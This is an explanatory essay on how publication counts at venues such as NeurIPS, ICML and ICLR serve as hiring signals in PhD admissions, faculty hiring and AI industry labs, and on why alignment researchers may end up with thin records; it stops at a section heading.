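# Publication counts as a hiring signal in machine learning, and the cost of a thin record

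## What is a publication record in machine learning, and who reads it?

A publication record is the list of a researcher's papers, with the venue that accepted each one, the researcher's place in the order of authors and sometimes the number of citations. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, papers at a few very selective conferences count most. The main ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). University committees, companies and funders read these records when they choose people, usually in a hurry, even though two entries that look alike can stand for quite different things.

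### Why the field publishes at conferences

In most sciences, researchers discuss unfinished work at conferences and publish finished work in journals. Computer science relies mainly on conferences for both, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues note in *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction. The conferences' program committees do most of the peer review, in which other researchers in the field vet papers.

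One attraction of conferences is that they have fixed deadlines. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gave 6 May as the last day for full papers and 24 September, twenty weeks later, as the day authors would hear the outcome. A journal takes papers all year round, and its editors can send one back for revision several times with no fixed end. Speed matters more in machine learning than in slower fields because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, reviewers judge computing papers above all on novelty, so authors have to show that their work came first.

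### The path of one paper

Suppose a doctoral student submits a paper to NeurIPS in May 2026, with her supervisor and two collaborators as co-authors. The main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) allows nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices, and requires authors to remove anything that identifies them. The four enter their names in the submission form, where reviewers cannot see them. After the deadline, they can change the order of the names but cannot add or remove anyone.

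Reviewers then read the paper independently. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, which follows the main track's timetable, they had from 29 May to 25 June. In a retrospective on that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per submission.

On 22 July the student sees her reviews. She has five days to write a reply, then a week of discussion with the reviewers and the area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers. The reviewers and the area chair then spend another week talking without her. She may report new results in her reply but may not upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. Because its calendar is fixed, a conference has to reject a paper that needed two more months, whereas a journal editor could ask for a missing experiment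 and wait for it.

The area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that area chairs' judgment in this step "largely determines our program". Area chairs seldom overrule unanimous reviewers, according to the handbook, so they mostly influence decisions on papers whose reviewers disagree.

If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the student prepares a final version with one extra page, and at least one author registers for the conference and presents the work there. If nobody does, NeurIPS can revoke the acceptance. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, she has two weeks to decide whether to make it public on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviewing. It would appear there as rejected, and NeurIPS would not count it as a publication.

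More often, authors revise and try again. ICLR meets in April, ICML in July and NeurIPS in December, so another deadline is rarely far off. Conferences forbid authors to have the same work under review at two archival venues (those where acceptance counts as formal publication) at once. The next reviewers start more or less fresh, since NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews. A paper rejected at one conference can be accepted at the next because it improved or because it drew different reviewers, who often disagree. Either way, the entry on the student's record is the same and doesn't show how many attempts the paper took.

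### What an entry stands for

The paper in this example is a main-track paper because it went through full review. A workshop paper can carry the same conference's name. Workshops are small meetings on narrow topics that run alongside the main event. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 of them from 454 valid proposals and left each to issue its own call for papers. Workshop organizers review more lightly, and because most workshops are not archival, authors can show early work there and submit a fuller version to the main track later. Careful institutions count the two separately. MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 94 of them main papers and 16 workshop papers. On an individual's CV, "NeurIPS 2026" alone could mean either.

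Machine learning also has journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the newer *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accept papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS (2026) invites some journal papers for presentation at the conference. There were 88 in 2026, compared with thousands of papers in the main track.

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post in a public repository, usually arXiv, without waiting for peer review. The repository screens submissions for problems such as plagiarism and normally posts them within days. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed venue, so a preprint on a CV will probably be published, though several conferences may already have rejected it. Career pressure is one reason researchers post preprints. A researcher about to start as an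 assistant professor told the interviewers that, with annual reviews and a tenure decision ahead, you want to get a paper out somewhere, "whether it's arXiv or not".

Accepted conference papers also come in grades. Researchers present nearly all of them as posters, standing beside a printed summary and answering questions. The organizers select a minority as spotlights and a smaller group as orals, which are talks in front of an audience. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, an unofficial tally, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals. Orals were more common at ICLR 2026. ICLR (2026) reports 224 among 5,357 accepted papers, or about 4%, compared with roughly 1.5% at NeurIPS 2025.

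By convention, a paper's first author did most of the work, the last author is the senior person who supervised it, and those in the middle contributed anything from a few conversations to half the experiments. Pairs of authors sometimes mark themselves as equal contributors, and some theoretical papers list names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. The convention rests on trust, since NeurIPS lets authors reorder their names freely even after acceptance. Large teams also put some strain on it. In *NeurIPS 2026*, an analysis for the cloud computing company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) found that 7% of that year's NeurIPS papers and 14% of ICLR's had ten or more authors, each of whom can add the paper to their record.

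### How many papers there are

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counts every paper at five leading AI conferences: the three above and two broader ones, AAAI and IJCAI. The total rose about tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, though this slightly overstates the growth because IJCAI did not meet in 2014.

The growth has continued since. For 2026, Sokolov and Kogan report 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. Together, these three conferences had about 19,600 papers, well above the total for all five conferences two years earlier. The organizers published their own submission figures in ICLR's retrospective, ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and, for the previous year's meeting, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

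| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

The ICML total is exactly 200 higher than Sokolov and Kogan's, which looks like an error in one of the two, but the acceptance rate is about a quarter with either figure. ICLR accepted about a quarter of all submissions, but 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. The rates differ because authors withdrew 5,042 submissions before a decision and the organizers removed another 779 for breaking rules.

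Acceptance rates have changed much less than the number of papers. NeurIPS described its 2025 rate as similar to earlier years, while ICLR's fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Main tracks still reject most submissions, but far more people now have a main-track paper, and some have a great many. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 per author, with a limit of one for submissions by authors it classes as new.

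### Who reads a record, and why they count

PhD admissions committees, made up mostly of professors, read the publication records of applicants, who may have one paper or none. Computer science departments read the records of candidates for professorships, who may have dozens. Industry labs, the research arms of technology companies, look at records when they hire scientists and engineers. So do alignment organizations, the nonprofits and company teams that work on making AI systems safe. Records are also read by fellowships, which take people, often newcomers, for a few months of supervised research, and by grantmakers, which pay individuals or small groups to pursue their own projects.

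None of these readers can directly observe whether a person will do good research in future, so they rely on signals. A signal is something an employer can observe and uses to infer an ability it cannot observe. It works to the extent that people with the ability find it easier to produce than people without it. An accepted main-track paper meets this test at least in part, because it normally takes months of skilled work and several strangers with relevant expertise have looked for faults in it. Papers that an AI wrote, or that the supposed author bought, do not meet this test.

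Hiring committees count papers partly because reading them takes too long. Suppose a committee member has 150 applications and spends ten minutes on each, for a total of 25 hours. Reading a single paper closely, possibly in an unfamiliar subfield, could take two hours, the time set aside for twelve applicants. Counting papers at known venues takes seconds and lets the member rely on reviewers who did read them. It also gives colleagues from different specialties a number they can compare when agreeing on a shortlist.

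Work suits this kind of reading when it is legible, meaning that an outsider can judge its quality quickly. An accepted paper is legible, and so is a software tool that thousands of people use. A forty-page argument on a personal website is much less legible, even if it is good, because an outsider can judge it only by reading it and thinking it through.

### Alignment research and the thin record

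This matters a lot in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and how to check that they do. The research can be conceptual or empirical, and many people do both. Conceptual research clarifies problems, definitions or arguments, often without experiments. For example, a researcher might ask what it would mean for an AI model to deceive its developers rather than just be wrong, and argue that a popular safety test can't distinguish the two. Empirical research investigates such questions by experimenting on models. Another researcher might train a model to conceal a fact and measure how often the same test catches it.

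Unlike the first project, the second has the usual parts of a conference paper, with a method, a baseline and a table of results. Coakley and colleagues classed 92% of the 56,800 papers they examined as empirical, and much of the rest is presumably mathematics, with theorems a reviewer can check. An argument with neither experiments nor proofs is an unusual submission to a top venue.

A researcher who works this way for a few years may end up with a thin record, meaning few or no papers for the person's career stage. Some people have thin records because they have done little, and others because they worked hard on things that didn't lead to publications. A reader can't tell these groups apart from the record alone.

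A researcher can end up with a thin record because their projects failed. Most attempts at something new do not succeed, and dropping a hopeless project early is often the right decision, but it produces nothing to list. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to publish null results where editors and reviewers do not favour them. NeurIPS has a "Negative Results" category for papers that contribute an understanding of such a result, but the bar "is expected to be high", according to its handbook. A paper that shows that an idea did not work, but not why, is unlikely to meet it.

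Other work succeeds but has no obvious venue, like the argument about deception above. The NeurIPS handbook offers a "Concept & Feasibility" category for high-risk ideas with preliminary results, with the same warning about the bar. The conference also runs a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Sokolov and Kogan report that this track received 969 submissions in 2026. Many conceptual researchers skip conferences and post their arguments on public forums and blogs, where other specialists may read them closely but a hurried hiring committee probably will not.

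The third reason for a thin record is secrecy. A company may forbid its staff to publish findings about an unreleased model or a security weakness that others could exploit. A researcher can spend two productive years on such work and leave with no publications from it, and may not be free to describe it in an interview either.

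## How do universities weigh papers in PhD admissions and faculty hiring?

University committees admitting doctoral students or hiring professors weigh papers along with letters of recommendation and the reputation of the candidate's university. Candidates with one of these advantages often have the others, so it is hard to tell how much papers matter on their own.

### How a department reads a PhD application

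In the United States, a PhD place in computer science usually comes with funding, and in most departments a particular professor has to want the student. In *A Five-Minute Guide to Ph.D. Program Applications*, Guo (2016), a professor at the University of California San Diego, describes an application as a request for about $500,000 and five years of a professor's time. Guo therefore looks for people who have already published in their subfield or seem likely to soon.

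CS Guides' *How Applications are Evaluated* describes how two large public departments, at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, evaluate applications. A committee reads each application first. Michigan's committee for 2024–25 had ten professors, three staff members and one graduate student. The professors split the applications by broad topic and pass promising ones to colleagues who work in the applicant's area. At Michigan, each professor who evaluates an application scores its academic record, recommendation letters, experience, statement and overall quality, and adds comments that other professors can see. Papers have no separate score, so readers presumably count them under experience.

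A professor who likes an application then has to decide whether to give the applicant a place. In her first year as an assistant professor at Amherst, one of the guide's contributors scanned about 100 applications that named a software engineering professor. She read 20 of them in detail, interviewed 10 people and made 4 offers. Few professors search the files this thoroughly. More often they read what the committee sends them, or look up an applicant whom a friend at another university has recommended. Some programmes instead admit students to the department, and the students find a supervisor later.

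Committee members read applications quickly. Guo, for example, gets around 150 a year and spends three to five minutes on each, sorting them into good, middling and bad piles. In 2016, Guo spent up to 30 seconds on the CV, a minute on the statement of purpose and another 30 seconds on grades and test scores, and rejected weak applicants before opening their recommendation letters. By 2020 there were so many applications that Guo had started reading the letters first and rejecting anyone whose letters weren't about research. Under that system, a paper on the CV helps a great deal if a referee can explain what the applicant did on it, but doesn't help an applicant whose referees only praise their coursework.

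Papers also give professors something short to remember. According to CS Guides, faculty often compare applicants using one-sentence summaries. In its example, a professor who can fund one student has to choose between an applicant who published a study of programmers and one with a lot of teaching experience "but no submitted research work". An applicant whose best work takes ten minutes to explain will do badly in that kind of comparison.

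Papers can't help an applicant if the right person never reads the application. CS Guides warns that a very low grade average can keep an applicant with several publications from getting enough readers at a selective school. An applicant who has worked on operating systems but also lists theory as an interest may be read by a theorist who can't judge the work and doesn't pass the application on.

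### Are papers optional?

In *What criteria are used to evaluate students for admission to the department?*, the University of Texas at Austin invites applicants to send "publications (if any)" and says that no one factor decides the outcome. But it lists "paper(s)" among the things a strong applicant might have, along with high test scores, good grades, strong letters and an internship at a prestigious lab.

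The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, advises students in *The Graduate School Application Form* that a paper at a well-known conference will help, and that departments may ignore the poor grades of an applicant who has such a paper. It also says that applicants have a low chance of getting into a good programme if they come from a lower-ranked university, have no published research and have no referees the reviewers know.

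Tim Dettmers, who was admitted to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities, wrote in 2018 that people could once get into a machine learning PhD without publications but that "this is often no longer the case". He called the trend "publication inflation", meaning that each paper counts for less as more applicants have one.

Dettmers also gave figures for one top programme, broken down by type of applicant. These must be shares of the students who got in, because they add up to 99%, although Dettmers introduced them as chances of admission. Graduates of the top two undergraduate universities who had one to three papers made up 38%. Two other groups, from universities that were neither in the top 20 nor the best in their country, made up 5% each. Students in one had more than four papers, and those in the other had more than three plus an award. Every group had at least one paper,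 which suggests that papers were close to a requirement at this programme. Applicants from less famous universities also seem to have needed more of them. The figures don't show how many people with the same papers the programme rejected. Dettmers had hard figures for universities and publications but had to make assumptions about letters and personal connections.

A more recent example shows how easily such claims get exaggerated. In a June 2026 post about a new lab at Imperial College London, Jonathan Richard Schwarz first said that every successful applicant had several first-author papers, then corrected this to say that several of them did. The corrected claim leaves room for applicants with one paper or none, but it still means that some students now start a PhD with a record one might expect of someone finishing one.

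This is consistent with what departments say officially, because a department can have no rule about papers and still admit mostly people who have them, if enough of those people apply.

### How many people compete for a place

The University of Pennsylvania's *Graduate Program Admissions Statistics* show that competition for its computer science PhD has grown. The department admitted almost exactly the same number of doctoral students in 2023, the latest year posted, as in 2016, while the number of applicants more than tripled.

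| Autumn | Applicants | Admitted | Enrolled | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 424 | 91 | 25 | 21.5% |
| 2019 | 826 | 86 | 44 | 10.4% |
| 2021 | 1,141 | 79 | 45 | 6.9% |
| 2023 | 1,508 | 92 | 38 | 6.1% |

In the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, 125 departments reported 47,267 doctoral applications for 2025, and 141 reported 5,955 offers. That is at most about one offer for every eight applications, since more departments reported offers than applications. Among 63 departments that the association tracks over time, applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025. Michigan made 109 offers in 2025, and applicants accepted 58.

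These figures cover all of computing. Machine learning is probably more competitive, and Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* describes AI-related fields as "absolutely flooded with applicants". An applicant's chances can also differ from the department's overall admission rate, because people compete mainly within a research area. Guo estimates that a department might have three relevant professors with up to four places each, so an applicant is competing for around ten places, or none if those professors aren't taking students that year.

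The growth in applications may overstate the growth in applicants, because each person can apply to more departments. The CRA suggests applying to at least 8 to 10, while Guo suggests 10 to 20, and if everyone moved from ten applications to twenty, the total would double. A committee choosing 92 people out of 1,508 can probably be pickier about research experience than one choosing 91 out of 424, but Pennsylvania's figures can't confirm this because they don't show how many of the people it admitted had papers.

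### What admissions data show about papers

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest relevant dataset, which covers 171,347 applications to PhD programmes in all fields at one large US public university between 2013 and 2023. The university admitted 15% of applicants. The paper compares people who applied to the same programme in the same year and estimates how their chance of admission varied with grades, test scores, previous university, referees and other characteristics.

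A place on a formal undergraduate research programme was associated with an 8.1-percentage-point higher chance of admission. Having studied at one of the world's top 25 universities, rather than one outside the top 250, was associated with an 11.7-point higher chance. A grade average one full point higher, such as 4.0 instead of 3.0, was associated with a 14.1-point higher chance. Each extra point on the h-index of an applicant's most prominent referee was also associated with an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. Having a referee with an h-index of 60 instead of 20 would therefore be associated with a chance of admission about 4 points higher.

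The dataset doesn't record applicants' earlier papers. Attendance at the research programmes is the closest substitute, since some of the students who attended presumably published something. But the 8.1 points could equally reflect a good letter from the supervisor, or that these programmes choose strong students.

Xiang and colleagues focused mainly on applicants who change fields, such as a physicist applying to study computer science. An average change of field was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, about the same as losing 0.06 of a grade point. Having a referee who publishes in the new field seemed to remove roughly three quarters of this penalty, though the effect was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures. If the effect is real, it suggests that committees trust a letter more when its writer is in their own field.

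The same study offers weak evidence on whether committees are right to favour research experience. Among students who enrolled, it found no detectable difference in graduation rates between those who had been on an undergraduate research programme and those who hadn't. But the committee had already selected these students, and those admitted without research experience probably had other strengths, such as exceptional letters, which could hide a real advantage of experience.

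In *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017), Schumann, Counts and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict decisions from past examples, on real applications and decisions from one of the largest computer science graduate programmes in the US. The features they named included grades, test scores, universities and letters, but not papers. The classifier matched 77.8% of the department's PhD decisions. Papers could still have affected its predictions indirectly, because letters often describe them. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the department's rejection rate. If the department rejected nine applicants in ten, a program that always predicted rejection would be right 90% of the time.

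Kalhor and Bahrak (2023), in *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students*, studied students admitted to the top 25 North American computer science programmes. Highly ranked universities supplied more of them. In 2.9% of student and adviser pairs, both had gone to the same undergraduate university, compared with 0.9% of random pairs. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that professors prefer students from their own university, but students may also be more likely to apply to professors who studied where they did. The dataset includes publication counts for the professors but not the students, and no rejected applicants.

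None of these studies isolates the effect of papers on PhD admission. To do that, researchers would need the files of both successful and unsuccessful applicants, including their papers and letters. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of a paper from that of the supervisor who helped write it and then wrote the letter. A cleaner test would be an experiment in which professors scored invented applications that were identical except for one paper.

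### How departments shortlist candidates for professorships

A department hiring an assistant professor typically asks for a full CV, a research statement, a teaching statement and letters of recommendation. A committee uses these to decide whom to invite to campus, where candidates give a talk and meet the faculty. Most applicants are not invited, so the committee judges them only on these documents.

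Many researchers think getting an academic interview depends on how many papers a candidate has. Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, repeat the claim that a new PhD needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview. Their paper is about software engineering and draws on a survey of 280 researchers in that field. They don't report how many papers interviewed candidates had, so the number ten is best read as what people in the field believe.

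The belief that departments rank students by number of papers can be self-fulfilling. Students who believe it write more papers, which leaves committees with longer records to read and less time for each paper. Committees then count papers instead of reading them, which gives the next group of students reason to believe the same thing. More than 18% of the survey's respondents had been authors on over 20 software engineering papers in the previous three years. Nobody leads that many projects in three years, and growing author lists make such totals easier to reach.

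University rankings also give departments a reason to count papers. The website CSRankings ranks computer science departments by how much their professors publish at selective conferences. *Scholar Ranking 2023* (2023) explains that the site takes its data from DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science. The study proposes a ranking based on citations and compares both with the better-known one from US News & World Report. CSRankings differed from US News more than the citation ranking did, especially among the top 60 departments. To rise on CSRankings, a department needs professors who publish often at the listed conferences, because the site doesn't count reputation, textbooks or widely used software.

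Rankings that count papers at listed conferences affect hiring even if everyone on the committee would prefer to judge ideas. Suppose two candidates seem equally good, but one publishes four papers a year at those conferences and the other publishes one. Hiring the first will do more for the department's ranking, which the head of department may have to explain to a dean who isn't a computer scientist. Shaw and colleagues give a similar, plausible account in which ranking schemes influence promotion policies, which then push professors to submit more papers, but they don't measure any of these effects.

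### The advice to judge a few papers

For more than a decade, the Computing Research Association (CRA) has been telling departments to stop counting publications. Its 2015 memo by Friedman and Schneider, *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, recommended judging candidates for a first post on their "top one or two publications", together with their letters and research statement. Candidates would choose papers to which they had contributed significantly. For tenure, the permanent position that an assistant professor can earn after several years, committees would look at three to five papers or other products such as software systems. The CRA committee behind the memo had interviewed the heads of more than 75 academic and industry computing units.

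Friedman and Schneider saw some of the difficulties themselves. Researchers might avoid joining projects that they didn't lead, because those papers would never be among their best two. They might also take fewer risks, since a year spent on an idea that doesn't work out could leave them without one of the two papers their whole case depends on. Friedman and Schneider also predicted that pressure for higher numbers would soon return even if departments changed their expectations.

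At two hours a paper, reading two papers for each of 150 candidates takes 600 hours, while doing the same for a shortlist of ten takes 40. A committee can follow the memo's advice when choosing among finalists, but it needs a faster way to pick the shortlist.

Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, gave the CRA's view ten years later. They repeat that quality matters more than quantity, but say that counting has increased because the volume of papers has grown and colleagues may no longer be able to read a candidate's work in full. They suggest that counting may have contributed to plagiarism, to journals that publish almost anything for a fee and to rings of reviewers who approve each other's papers. They accept the venue as a "useful, but not definitive" guide to quality, noting that selective venues publish some minor papers and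 good papers sometimes appear elsewhere.

A companion document, the Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), recommends that universities compare researchers by the standards of their own subfield, because publishing habits vary so much within computing. It also recommends giving credit for software, datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Both practices would help candidates whose best work isn't a conference paper, provided someone on the committee can judge it.

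The CRA's own account suggests that many departments didn't take the advice, and Shaw and colleagues say that it "has not, in isolation, been successful". They think it changed only one part of the system, while funders, conferences and ranking organizations kept rewarding numbers. Neither group surveyed departments about how they read applications, so some may follow the memo closely. But both groups are experienced people describing their own field, and they agree that counting papers is still common.

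Shaw and colleagues mention another idea, from the computer scientist John Hopcroft, who suggested picking three papers at random from the CV and judging the candidate on those. This would take about as long as reading three chosen papers, but it would also penalize padding. If a candidate has five excellent papers and no others, any three will be excellent. If the same person adds 15 weak papers, the chance that all three are excellent falls below 1%, while a pure count would quadruple the candidate's score. But a random draw can miss a person's one great paper, which a committee ought to care about most.

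### Prestige and productivity in faculty hiring

The best evidence on how papers affect faculty hiring comes from *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016). It covers 2,659 computer science professors who earned their PhD at one of 205 departments in the US and Canada and started their first assistant professorship at one of the same departments between 1970 and 2011.

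Way and colleagues ranked a department as more prestigious if other highly ranked departments hired its graduates. In the ranking that best fitted the data, only 12% of people had moved to a more prestigious department than the one that trained them. They measured productivity by counting each person's papers in DBLP up to one year after the job began and comparing the total with what was normal in the person's subfields.

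They then built a model of the job market. For each year, it filled the openings one at a time from that year's new professors, with prestigious departments tending to choose early. The chance that a department picked a particular person depended on characteristics such as prestige and productivity. The researchers added these characteristics one by one, each time choosing the one that most reduced the model's errors in predicting where people had really gone.

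The gap in prestige between a person's PhD department and the hiring department mattered most, followed by the number of papers and then the prestige of the hiring department. Adding a postdoc, a temporary research job after the PhD, made little difference once the model included papers, which suggests that a postdoc helped people mainly by giving them time to publish.

Amato and colleagues report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, while the share hired straight from a PhD fell from 38% to 30%. Someone finishing a PhD today is therefore more likely to compete with people who have had extra years to build a record.

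Way and colleagues also estimated that a woman needed about one more paper than an otherwise similar man to get an equivalent job, although adding gender didn't significantly improve the model. They describe one paper as roughly a 10% increase, which implies that a typical new professor had about ten papers of all kinds a year into the job. If Shaw and colleagues' figure of ten good papers is roughly right, candidates now need about as many good papers to get an interview as those earlier professors had in total at that point.

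The study includes only people who got jobs, so it shows how papers affected where people were hired, but not how many they needed to be hired at all. It counted a short workshop paper the same as a main-track paper, and a middle author the same as a first author. Some of the papers it counted came out after the department had made its decision. The data stop in 2011, before the boom in machine learning.

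The prestige ranking came from hiring patterns, so it was bound to predict hiring fairly well. But it also agreed closely with the US News ranking, so it probably captures something that people in the field recognize. A famous PhD department could help a candidate because committees are swayed by the name, or because the department picked stronger students and trained them better, in ways that don't show up in the number of papers. Way and colleagues' model can't separate these explanations.

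Other studies find the same concentration. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that 78% of professors at the top 25 computer science institutions had a PhD from a top 25 institution. Kalhor and Bahrak more recently put the figure at 74%. According to *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, only 13% of US professors in mathematics and computing work at a university more prestigious than the one where they did their PhD.

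The 2019 study found that Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon supplied a much larger share of North American computer science faculty than of new PhDs, so the number of PhDs they train can explain at most part of their share of faculty jobs.

### The case for counting papers

The best reason for committees to consider papers is that prestige strongly influences their decisions. An unknown student can write a paper but can't quickly get a degree from a famous university or a recommendation from someone the committee knows. Reviewers at NeurIPS don't see the authors' names, so a student at an obscure university can, in principle, compete on the same terms as one at Stanford. If committees ignored papers, they would have to rely more on letters and universities, and people without connections would probably do worse.

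In Way and colleagues' data, people who moved to a more prestigious department had published slightly more, relative to their subfields, than people who moved to a less prestigious one. However, the two groups' medians differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and few people moved up at all. Papers seem to have helped outsiders a little, but not nearly enough to offset the advantage of a famous PhD department.

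Writing papers is also easier for some students than for others. A student needs a supervisor with time to help, and often experienced co-authors and expensive computing. These are more common at the universities that already have the famous referees. The Computing Research Association tells students from schools with little research that some departments may lower their expectations, but students can't count on this. Wealthier families can also pay for research programmes that give school students an early start.

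Fairness is a better reason to read papers than to count them. One good paper can show a committee that an unknown applicant can do research, and it does so more convincingly than a letter from a referee the committee doesn't know. A fifth paper adds much less evidence of ability. It mostly shows that the applicant has spent several years in a productive group, and applicants with that experience are usually the ones with well-known referees.

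## What do industry research labs ask for?

AI companies compete with universities for PhD graduates, and some of their research teams also want papers at top venues. Other teams accept software, a competition result or a blog post. Requirements can differ as much between two teams at one company as between companies.

### Papers and PhDs in job adverts

Outside alignment teams, labs hire for roughly three kinds of research job. A research scientist proposes and tests new ideas, a research engineer builds the software and runs large experiments, and a resident is a paid trainee who joins a research team for a few months.

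Google DeepMind sets stricter requirements for some scientist posts than for others. For *Research Scientist, Information Quality*, it wants a PhD and a "strong publication record" at venues such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning*, it wants a track record "including peer-reviewed publications", but accepts equivalent practical experience instead of a PhD. In July 2026 it advertised a very similar post, *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026), and asked for "contributions to peer-reviewed publications", which a middle author could satisfy.

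*Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026) has an even lower minimum of one or more "publication submissions" to conferences, journals or public repositories. Taken literally, this means that a single preprint or rejected paper would be enough. Meeting the requirement shows that an applicant has taken a project as far as a manuscript, but it doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion of it.

Other DeepMind teams accept alternatives to papers. *Research Scientist, World Models, DeepMind* (2026), a job on models that predict how a scene will change, calls for experience in "releases, publications, or open source projects". The lab accepts deployed systems for *Research Scientist, Strategic Bets, DeepMind*, and "publications or high-quality projects" for *Research Scientist, Science of Post-Training and Reinforcement Learning*. Such teams have reason to be flexible, since a strong candidate's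 last employer may not have let them publish. Elsewhere at Google, the preferred qualifications for *Research Scientist, Paradigms of Intelligence* include first-author or last-author papers at top venues, so a long list of middle authorships might not help much.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not mention papers in its April 2026 advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The company lists a master's degree or PhD among the qualifications, but the minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The salary is $350,000 to $850,000. In an earlier advert, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, Anthropic listed the same qualifications and a salary of $340,000 to $425,000.

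In 2026, OpenAI recruited undergraduates and recent graduates for full-time research jobs paying $295,000. According to the advert, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort*, it looked mainly for high placings in mathematics and programming competitions, and research was one of several other ways to qualify. OpenAI also runs a six-month residency, which is open to people with no formal training in the field, according to its *Residency 2026* advert. A December 2025 posting for the residency lists pay of $18,300 a month.

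| Employer and role | Papers or their equivalent | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Information Quality | "strong publication record" at top venues | PhD |
| Google DeepMind, Reinforcement Learning | "peer-reviewed publications" | PhD preferred, or equivalent experience |
| Google DeepMind, Language | one or more "publication submissions" | PhD or equivalent experience |
| Google DeepMind, World Models | "releases, publications, or open source projects" | PhD or equivalent experience |
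| Anthropic, Pre-training | papers not mentioned; "proven track record of building complex systems" | master's or PhD listed; bachelor's or equivalent as minimum |
| OpenAI, Early Career Cohort | "technical competitions, research, or ambitious independent projects" | open to current undergraduates |
| OpenAI, Residency | open to "independent builders" | open to "self-taught engineers" |

Anthropic is also unusual in offering no internships. At many companies, an internship is the usual way for a PhD student to show what they can do before applying for a permanent job.

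Adverts show what labs say they want, but not whom they hire. A team that accepts "equivalent practical experience" could still hire only people with PhDs. Listed requirements can also be less strict than they look. In the earlier pre-training advert, Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

### From the CV to an offer

Some labs look for candidates before anyone applies. Anthropic says in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* that it uses its own AI model to identify people to approach, but not to make hiring decisions. Such a search depends mostly on what people have made public, so papers and code probably help someone get noticed. Google uses AI tools to help assess applicants, according to its July 2026 advert for a *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind*.

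Exponent's *Deconstructing interviews at AI companies*, a commercial preparation guide, describes the hiring process for machine learning engineers at Anthropic. A recruiter first spends about 15 minutes on the candidate's background and interest in the company. The candidate then has an hour-long technical screen, which involves responding to an error message and proposing a solution. Those who pass have five more interviews. Two are technical, one on designing machine learning systems and one on running them; two cover behaviour and cultural fit; and one is with the hiring manager.

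In a 2025 version of its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, Anthropic tells candidates that they will write, run and debug code while sharing their screen, and that they can look things up as they normally would. It also says that interviewers care how candidates weigh one approach against another.

Papers matter most before these interviews start. A recruiter can ask about them, and a hiring manager may have read one, but in the coding interview candidates have to fix the same kind of bug however many papers they have. Writing papers may have taught a candidate things that help in the design interview, but so could building a product.

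Interviews for research scientist posts often include a talk in which candidates present their own work and answer questions. A paper is useful material, but one project is enough to fill an hour, and a middle author who ran a single experiment may struggle to explain why the team chose its method. Labs may also speak to referees, who can vouch for unpublished work.

Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in those interviews and will have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. This route gives someone who codes well but hasn't published a way into research that avoids the CV screen for research scientists.

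### Whether an accepted paper leads to a job

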